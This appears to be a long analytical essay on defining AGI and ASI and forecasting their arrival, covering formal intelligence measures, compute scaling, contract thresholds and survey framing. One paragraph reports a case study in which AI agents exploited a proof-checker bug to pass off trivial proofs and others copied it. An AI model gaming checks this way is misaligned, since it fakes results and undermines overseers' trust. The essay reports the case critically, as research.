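Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI has to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually every task people care about. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and predicting protein shapes, don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

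To make the standard for ASI more concrete, Google DeepMind imagines tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years, using 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better in one year or less. With 20,000 experts, it would have to beat 200,000 person-years of work. The top level of Google DeepMind's older "Levels of AGI" only required a system to outperform individual experts.

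The comparison fixes human technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, people could even match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer, which they couldn't do in ten years with 2010 technology.

Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter standard, under which an ASI working alone would have to do as well as the same ASI with a large group of people helping it. They rejected it, partly because people might use AI to extend their abilities far into the range of ASI, which would raise the standard again.

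### A score over every possible task

Behind these descriptions is a formal measure of intelligence by two of the report's co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions from psychology and summarised intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score turns this into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

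The agent is π, and μ is an environment, which determines what the agent observes and what reward it gets after each action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Σ sums the results over every environment a computer could simulate, and Υ is the agent's score.

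The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Here is a toy version with two agents and three tasks (real environments would need much longer programs):

| Task | K, in bits | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeating pattern | 2 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Play a simple board game | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
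| Run a laboratory | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1.0 |

Agent A: 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.0625 × 0.2 + 0 ≈ 0.263

Agent B: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.0625 × 1.0 + 0.001 × 1.0 ≈ 0.239

Agent A gets the higher score, even though it is hopeless at running a laboratory and B is perfect at it.

Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by considering every computable environment possible and simpler ones more probable. After each observation it revises those probabilities and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all the environments. It explores when it expects the knowledge to increase later rewards. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that no agent does better on the weighted average across environments, though AIXI doesn't get the best result in every one. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation.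 Programs can approximate it and improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions are too slow to be practical. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to search, so even tenfold growth in compute each year would add only about three bits a year.

Genewein and colleagues treat AGI and ASI as two regions on a continuum that ends with AIXI. In theory, compute alone could therefore take AI from AGI to ASI. In practice, as with chess, AI would also need better search methods.

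### Why nobody can use the score to draw the line

Genewein and colleagues accept that any boundary on a continuum is a choice, and say they don't need exact thresholds as long as an ASI scores well above an AGI. The essay *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, November 2026) again starts from a "continuum of general intelligence". This is reasonable for comparing possible routes to ASI, but a forecaster who wants to date ASI still has to decide where it begins.

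The score can't help with that decision, because nobody can calculate it. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, and there are infinitely many environments to test. So nobody knows the score of the median person, of GPT-6 Astra, or of any imagined ASI. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally.

The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of reference universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). A program's length varies with this choice, just as it varies with the programming language. Suppose the board game is a 2-bit program on a different machine and the pattern is a 4-bit one. Agent A's score in the toy example then falls to about 0.113 and B's rises to about 0.295, so B now ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

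Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the ranking. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how serious this problem is if there is no natural choice of machine. Switching machines adds at most a constant to K, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed-length interpreter program. This is the usual defence, but K is in the exponent of a task's weight, so a 100-bit interpreter could change that weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

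*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out another difficulty with the weighting. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones below that. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text. Designing a drug or running a company would surely take more than that to specify, unless someone picked a machine that made the description short. So two systems that are equally good at very simple tasks would have nearly the same score, even if only one could do the work of a whole research field. This undermines the assumption that an ASI would score well above an AGI.

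Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the score to tasks of interest to humans, now and in the future. That would help, but someone would then have to choose the tasks and their weights, which is the same problem that makes ordinary definitions of AGI vague.

The writer Mike Brock rejects the whole approach in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. But a forecaster doesn't need to settle that, because "better than 20,000 experts at nearly everything" would describe something important even if intelligence turned out to be many separate abilities.

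### The descriptions without the score

This leaves the comparison with people, which is understandable but would be very expensive to carry out. If each expert cost $100,000 a year, a single ten-year trial would cost $20 billion, and the experts could not use anything invented since 2010. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a benchmark is impractical. They add that people might not recognise an ASI if they gave it only mundane tasks.

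An easier substitute is to look at problems that specialists have failed to solve. AI has done well on some of these. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. But a result like this covers only one problem, and an ASI has to outperform specialists on virtually all problems, including those whose answers are harder to check.

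The standard for AGI refers to today's median person but doesn't specify which tools that person may use. Someone with a good chatbot can do much more than someone without one, so this standard could also rise with each new model.

There is also a large gap between the two definitions. A system that matched human experts at everything without exceeding them would be well above the median person but well below 20,000 experts. Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but leave it between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

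Several forecasts described earlier are about systems in or near this gap. Lifland and colleagues' Top-Expert-Dominating AI would not have to meet Google DeepMind's standard for ASI, and neither would the superintelligence that Patel thinks could plausibly arrive in 2027.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, rather than as a single system that researchers can compare with a single person. If so, the first AGI might already be a group, and it might grow into an ASI without any obvious change in kind.

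### If copies of an AGI add up to an ASI

If individual AIs stopped improving at about human level while effective compute kept growing, a developer could eventually run millions or billions of copies, each working orders of magnitude faster than today. Genewein and colleagues find it "hard to argue" that this wouldn't be the step from AGI to ASI, even if no single copy were a genius. On this view, whether scaling is enough for ASI matters less than whether developers can afford to scale for long enough.

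A person needs years of education, while a copy of an AI starts with everything the original has learned. If one copy becomes a good chemist, the developer can make a thousand more like it. Copies can also directly share what they learn, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so a large AI organisation might need fewer layers of management than a human one.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the difference with computer chips. An earlier study estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. That workforce took decades to build. A developer with AI researchers could start 18 times as many copies within hours by taking chips away from other work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, after about 15 months the developer could run all of them for what the original number cost.

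A rough calculation shows how this would connect the date of ASI to the date of AGI. Beating 20,000 experts who work for ten years, and doing it in one year, takes at least 200,000 copies if each does as much in a year as one expert. How soon a developer could run that many depends on how many it could afford at first and how fast capacity grows:

| Copies affordable when AGI arrives | Capacity grows 3× a year (better algorithms, no new chips) | 10× a year (Genewein and colleagues' effective compute) | 25× a year (a higher estimate they cite) |
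|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 years | 5.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 1,000 | 4.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months |

If the first AGI is so expensive that its developer can run only one copy, ASI comes years later and depends heavily on new chips. Freezing the chip supply would delay ASI by almost six years compared with tenfold growth. If the developer can run 100,000 copies from the start, AGI and ASI arrive in practically the same year, and freezing the supply would delay ASI by only about four months.

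The running cost of the first AGI matters a great deal, but forecasts based on the size of the largest training run don't include it. That cost should fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten.

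### What extra workers can't do

The table's figures are based on labour alone, as if the project needed nothing else, but some work can't be divided among more workers. Suppose the 20,000 experts spend two of their ten years on steps that must be done in order, and the rest of the work could be divided among any number of workers. A million copies thinking at human speed would finish the divisible work in about two months, but the sequential steps would still take two years, which is too slow to count as ASI. If each copy thought ten times as fast, the whole project would take less than three months.

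Extra speed is harder to get than extra copies, because adding chips speeds up a single chain of thought only so much. If the two years are spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, thinking faster doesn't help either. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough.

Copies of an AI may also be too alike to gain as much from working together as people do. Human groups outperform individuals partly because their members can work in parallel and know different things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical AIs would get the second benefit. For example, if 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies with the same 60% chance always give the same answer, the vote is right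 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

Large groups can spread bad ideas as well as good ones. In a 2026 case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and other agents quickly copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Adding more agents to a group like this could produce more false proofs instead of more valid ones.

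Another difficulty with the definitions is that an AGI only has to match the median person, while an ASI has to beat experts. Genewein and colleagues even let the human side rely on its best individual where that works better than a group. A million people of median ability, none of them trained in physics, would probably lose to a good physics department. To win, copies of an AGI would have to become experts. They might do this by studying at high speed, and the first AGI will probably be far above the median at many tasks anyway. But then the argument depends on an AGI that can learn a profession the way a capable student can, which is more than the definition requires.

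### More labour or better ideas

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in roughly the way people are smarter than chimpanzees.

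Running many fast copies of an AGI would give speed and collective superintelligence. Bostrom thought quality superintelligence could solve some problems that were, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of the other two. No number of chimpanzees would discover calculus, however fast they thought. If some scientific problems are as far beyond human minds as calculus is beyond chimpanzees, a billion human-level copies might not solve them either.

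Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test in which an AI must come up with general relativity using only what Einstein knew.

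Genewein and colleagues also suggest that creating entirely new ways of thinking, as relativity and quantum theory did, may be a defining requirement of ASI. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that copies would be enough. If every copy lacks the ability to form new concepts, a billion of them may lack it too. They reply that a collective could still far exceed AGI using existing concepts, which is plausible for much engineering but less so for the kind of discovery Hassabis has in mind.

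History offers some support for the other side. Human brains have changed little since long before science began, yet people went from stone tools to relativity by growing in number, specialising and writing things down. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. More labour therefore led, indirectly, to different kinds of ideas. But a population of copies might lack the few unusual individuals, like Einstein, that human populations contain.

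The copies also wouldn't have to be brilliant if they could build a system that was. Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two. In that case, a large population of human-level AIs would do AI research first, and quality superintelligence would follow after a delay. The models of self-improvement described earlier are attempts to estimate that delay.

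The argument from copies is therefore strongest for work that people can divide up and check, such as porting software or searching for security flaws. It is much weaker for "virtually all" tasks, the standard in the definition of ASI. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the main question may be which kinds of problems large groups can solve. Nobody has yet established "multi-agent scaling laws" to predict how much better a group gets as it grows.

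### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Copying is one of four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe, and they differ in how much they depend on new chips:

| Route | How it could lead to ASI | Need for more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers train larger models on more data and let them think for longer | High, and AI-generated training data uses compute too |
| New paradigms | Researchers replace today's methods with better ones | Uncertain: a new method might need far less, but may show its value only in a large model |
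| Groups of agents | Many AGIs work together as companies or markets | High, because more agents need proportionally more compute |
| Self-improvement | AI speeds up AI research | Lower if better software does most of the work, though experiments still use chips |

The routes can operate at the same time and reinforce one another.

A forecaster who expects ASI to come from scaling or from groups of agents should expect slower compute growth to delay ASI more than AGI, unless the first AGI needs very little compute to run. Someone who expects a software intelligence explosion should expect the opposite. The arrival of new paradigms is the hardest to forecast, and Genewein and colleagues consider predicting them almost impossible. So two people who agree on when AGI will arrive and how fast compute will grow can still reasonably disagree by years about when ASI will arrive.

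Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will stall at exactly human level, because that would require several of the obstacles they list to be insurmountable. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to progress fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. If they are right, much of the uncertainty about when ASI will arrive comes from uncertainty about when AGI will, and evidence that either will arrive sooner should usually be evidence that the other will too.

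## AGI and ASI as thresholds in tests, contracts and forecasts

Genewein and colleagues left the boundary between AGI and ASI rough, but contracts, tests and dated forecasts need a threshold that people can apply to a particular system. The thresholds in use vary so much that one system can count as AGI by some of them and fall far short by others. Some definitions of AGI are harder to meet than some definitions of ASI.

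### From a charter to a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, whether physical work counts, and which humans the systems have to outperform.

In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI therefore needs a forecast as well as a definition of AGI to keep the promise. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. That is close to the trigger, but the forecast covers the whole field and the trigger applies to a single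 project.

More money depended on the term AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In 2019 OpenAI spoke only of licensing "pre-AGI technologies". By 2023, according to documents that *The Information* reported on, the two companies had agreed that AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

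Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it also depends on customers and competitors. A company could earn $100 billion from a moderately useful product with enough customers, while a system that outperformed every scientist might earn little if competitors gave away something similar. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the profit test was also vague, because it didn't settle what it means for an AI to "generate" a profit. They also argue that such a threshold can reward companies for delay and for being vague about what their systems can do. Elon Musk, who also had a stake in whether OpenAI had reached AGI, claimed in a lawsuit against the company that GPT-4 was already a form of it.

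In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They dropped this plan in April 2026. The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced that month use calendar dates in place of a definition of AGI. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

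OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could then speak about AGI more freely. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler considers AGI a marketing term.

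Narayanan and Kapoor had argued the year before, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, that a company's declaration of AGI would give nobody else a reason to act. Microsoft was an exception at the time because it stood to lose its rights, but it no longer is.

### Percentiles and ten domains

Researchers have tried to replace the single line with a scale. In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system by how well it performs compared with people, and separately by whether it is narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarise the levels:

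| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) rates the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Virtuoso but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI because their abilities were broad but inconsistent. They grade autonomy separately, whereas OpenAI's charter includes it in the definition of AGI.

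Genewein and colleagues place their own AGI at level 2 and their ASI somewhat beyond level 5. The steps between levels are uneven. If ability follows a bell curve, going from the 50th percentile to the 90th takes 1.28 standard deviations, and going from there to the 99th takes 1.04. Beating everyone in a profession of a million people takes another 2.4. Percentiles also stop at 100, so a system that barely beats the best person gets the same top rating as one that is vastly better.

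Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. They propose adding five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the percentiles are not specified fully enough to settle a dispute.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, wanted something they could score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for this, they borrowed a well-supported theory of human intelligence, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides it into broad abilities. They use ten, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI:

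| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A forecast from these scores depends on whether the forecaster extends the trend in the total or in each domain. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, so at that rate a model would reach 100 in early 2029. But three of the ten domains didn't improve at all, so if each domain kept to its own trend, no model would ever reach 100.

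The total can also hide a serious gap. A system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next could still score 90, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) attributes this problem to plain averaging and proposes a measure based on coherence instead. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would go to the other extreme and give GPT-5 a zero.

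Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100 for AGI, so a system with such a gap doesn't count. But 100 is the maximum, so the score can't be used to identify ASI.

### Twice as far above the best

The AI Futures Project tries to place both lines on the same scale. Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) has to match the leading specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Its ASI has to exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional:

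ASI − best = 2 × (best − median)

Suppose the median professional scores 100 on a test and the best person scores 140. The gap is 40 points, so an ASI must score twice that above the best person, or 140 + 80 = 220. This works if the test has an interval scale, meaning that ten points represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. Adding 50 to every score or doubling them all doesn't change whether a system qualifies, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is.

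Few measures of skill have such a scale, and other ways of rescaling do change the answer. Say the median professional takes eight hours to do a job and the best person takes four:

| Scale | Median | Best | ASI | Time an ASI may take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per job | 8 | 4 | −4 | Impossible |
| Jobs per eight-hour day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 hours |
| Doublings of the median's speed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 hour |

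All three scales describe the same two people. If an AI matched the best person today and then doubled in speed every year, it would never become an ASI on the first scale, but it would become one after one year on the second and after two years on the third.

The AI Futures Project deals with this by measuring the gaps in standard deviations. It imagines an unlimited number of people produced by the same process as the real professionals, for instance on parallel Earths, asks what share of them the AI would beat, and converts that share into a position on a bell curve. It takes the median from an imaginary population in which everyone who sat the SAT, the American college admissions test, has trained for the job, so that the result doesn't depend on the profession's size or competence.

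This fixes the units, but it sets the threshold beyond the range of any human data. The best of 1,000 people is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so an ASI would have to be 9.3 above it. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²⁰ is that good, and 10²⁰ is a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. If the best person is chosen from a million instead, the threshold rises to one in 5 × 10⁴⁵. No test that compares systems with people could distinguish a system at the first threshold from one at the second.

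A more practical description of TED-AI is a system that could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. ASI has to do those jobs too, at the higher standard, so the difficulty with scales also applies here.

### Jagged abilities

A system has jagged capabilities when it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes today's AI this way. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the underlying skills, and rejects the common reply that the intelligence is already there and only needs better software around it.

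If AGI has to cover nearly all tasks, its date depends on whichever abilities reach the required level last. The others keep improving in the meantime, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

That alone doesn't bring ASI any closer to AGI, because ASI requires the slow abilities too. The time between AGI and ASI depends on how fast the last of those abilities passes through the human range. Suppose an AI already exceeds the ASI standard at everything except the test on which the best person scores 140 and an ASI needs 220. If its score on this test rises by 10 points a year, it takes eight years to go from matching the best person to ASI. At 80 points a year, it takes one. If a single new model goes from below 100 to above 220, AGI and ASI arrive together.

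Abilities sometimes do improve that quickly. In under six months, leading models went from scoring almost nothing on the ARC-AGI-3 games to needing fewer actions than the typical successful person. Long-term memory might improve as suddenly, because a model that could reliably store and use new information would not be limited to the amount a person can remember. Judgement that takes months of feedback to acquire seems less likely to jump.

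Under some definitions, ASI could come before AGI. The 2023 survey of AI researchers defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, while the AI Futures Project requires ASI to excel only at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. A system far better than the best people at 97% of tasks but worse than an ordinary worker at the other 3% could qualify as ASI without meeting the survey's definition.

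### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system from late 2026 shows how much the definitions differ. If paid cognitive work is divided into ten kinds of equal value, the system beats every human at three of them and the median skilled adult at three more. It does worse than the median skilled adult at the other four, and worse than even an unskilled adult at one of those, learning a job over several months. On the ten-domain test, it gets full marks in seven domains, half marks in two and zero in the last, long-term memory storage. It needs little supervision and could earn its owner $100 billion in profit.

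| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, cognitive work only | AGI | It outperforms the median worker at 60% of the work |
| OpenAI's charter, all work | Not AGI | If half of paid work is physical, the figure is 30% |
| The reported 2023 contract | AGI | It could earn $100 billion |
| "Levels of AGI", counting most tasks | Competent AGI | It beats the median skilled adult at six kinds of work |
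| "Levels of AGI", counting every task | Below Emerging | It does one kind of work worse than an unskilled adult |
| Ten-domain score | Not AGI | It scores 80 |
| TED-AI | Not reached | It matches top experts at only three kinds of work |
| AI Futures Project's ASI | Not reached | It would have to be TED-AI first |

"Levels of AGI" has two rows because *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* applies the threshold to most tasks, while *Defining AI Agents* describes it as a minimum across tasks. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is years away.

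People have had the same kind of dispute about real models. The commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra, using the same definition, disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google uses a much lower threshold. Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

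Other definitions set the threshold for AGI much higher. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or exceeds top experts in essentially everything, which no single person does. That is close to TED-AI and well above the median person, the level used in Genewein and colleagues' definition. Agüera y Arcas observes that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI.

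### What a phrase does to a date

The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. When the question was about all human occupations becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116.

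Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time it takes to put AI to work. But as the AI Futures Project quotes it, the second question was about when occupations become automatable, not when machines would actually replace everyone. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The two milestones should therefore arrive at about the same time, but the respondents' answers put them 69 years apart.

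People who picture a whole occupation, such as nursing, may think of obstacles that they overlook when they read about "tasks". It seems at least as likely that many respondents had no settled forecast. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, while the date for tasks moved by 13 years.

Even when the definition of AGI is fixed, forecasts can depend on whether researchers ask for the probability of AGI by a given year or the year by which AGI has a given probability. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. By comparison, halving the growth of compute delayed 99% automation of AI research by about seven years in Kwa's model. A forecaster who compares two surveys without checking the questions could therefore easily mistake a difference in wording for a disagreement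 about compute.

Agreeing on a definition would remove only some of the disagreement about timelines. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Whether to keep the words

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the term "AGI" has become almost useless. It was a roughly accurate guide to where AI was heading when AI was far from meeting any definition of it. Toner compares AGI to a cloud that looks like a single object from a distance. Today's models are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others', so people now take the term to mean different things. The problem is worse because AI is much better at some tasks than others, which spreads out the dates on which it meets each definition.

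One can accept all of this and still think that AGI is a real milestone, even without a precise boundary. But the sooner a forecast expects AGI, the more precisely it needs to define the term. "AGI" was precise enough for a forecast like Cotra's in 2020, whose median was 30 years away. It isn't precise enough for a forecast of AGI in 2027, because the gap between the dates when two definitions are met may be longer than the time left until 2027.

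Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still usable because today's AI is far enough from it. That may not last. On 30 November 2026, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that a company prove its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Brockman and Altman didn't say where the first limit should be, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, which is another way of expressing the loss that Pachocki had plotted. A rule like this needs a much more exact threshold than the word "superintelligence" provides.

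Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that AGI is both vague and the wrong goal. They say human intelligence isn't general, since people are good at what evolution prepared them for and can't see what abilities they lack. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. They conclude that definitions of AGI based on people aren't general, and that truly general ones are infeasible because no algorithm is best at every possible problem. They would rather aim for AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks.

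Demis Hassabis and Musk reply that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three. That is true, but their theorem covers all possible problems, most of which nobody will ever need to solve, so it doesn't rule out a single system that is best at everything people care about. Their proposal also doesn't make forecasting much easier, because someone still has to decide which tasks are important. An AI that had learned to outperform people at all those tasks would be hard to distinguish from many versions of ASI.

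Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that vague definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies, and that talk of AGI helps technology executives attract investment and avoid accountability. The history of the OpenAI contract fits the first claim well, since AGI was a profit target while investors were owed a return and became a "spiritual concept" once nothing depended on it. The ten-domain score fits less well, because it put the leading company's newest model at only 57%. Their argument is a good reason to ignore announcements of AGI, but not to expect slow progress, because a company's AI may still become able to do most people's work even if the company uses the term for commercial reasons.

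### Forecasting something narrower

Toner advises forecasters to name the change they expect and say what would cause it. Those worried about an intelligence explosion can forecast the full automation of AI research, which the Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher milestones cover in stages. Those worried about permanent job losses can forecast AI that adapts as well as people do. Toner also suggests forecasting AI that could keep itself supplied with energy and chips without human help. Altman and Brockman came close to this approach when they wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, a condition researchers can test.

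Thresholds can also be based on AI's effects. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes for a given job if an employer hires it after a trial without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make governments revisit their plans, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. Toner warns that a huge transformation might not show up clearly in economic statistics, and prefers physical measures such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

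Narrow milestones can be vague too. "More than half of AI research" and "most economically valuable work" both leave unclear what is being counted. But mistakes in narrow milestones are easier to find, because people can check one ability or effect without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

These thresholds also make the role of compute clearer. The AI Futures Project requires TED-AI to be able to do any 10% of remote jobs using half of the country's AI computing power. A system that only just met this standard would need 9.5 × 50%, or 4.75 times the country's AI computing power, to do 95% of the jobs at once. If the supply grew 2.5-fold a year and the software stayed the same, reaching that level would take another 20 months. If the software also became three times as efficient each year, it would take nine months. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do the work and when it will actually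 do it can therefore differ by a year or more because of chip supply alone, even if employers adopt it immediately.
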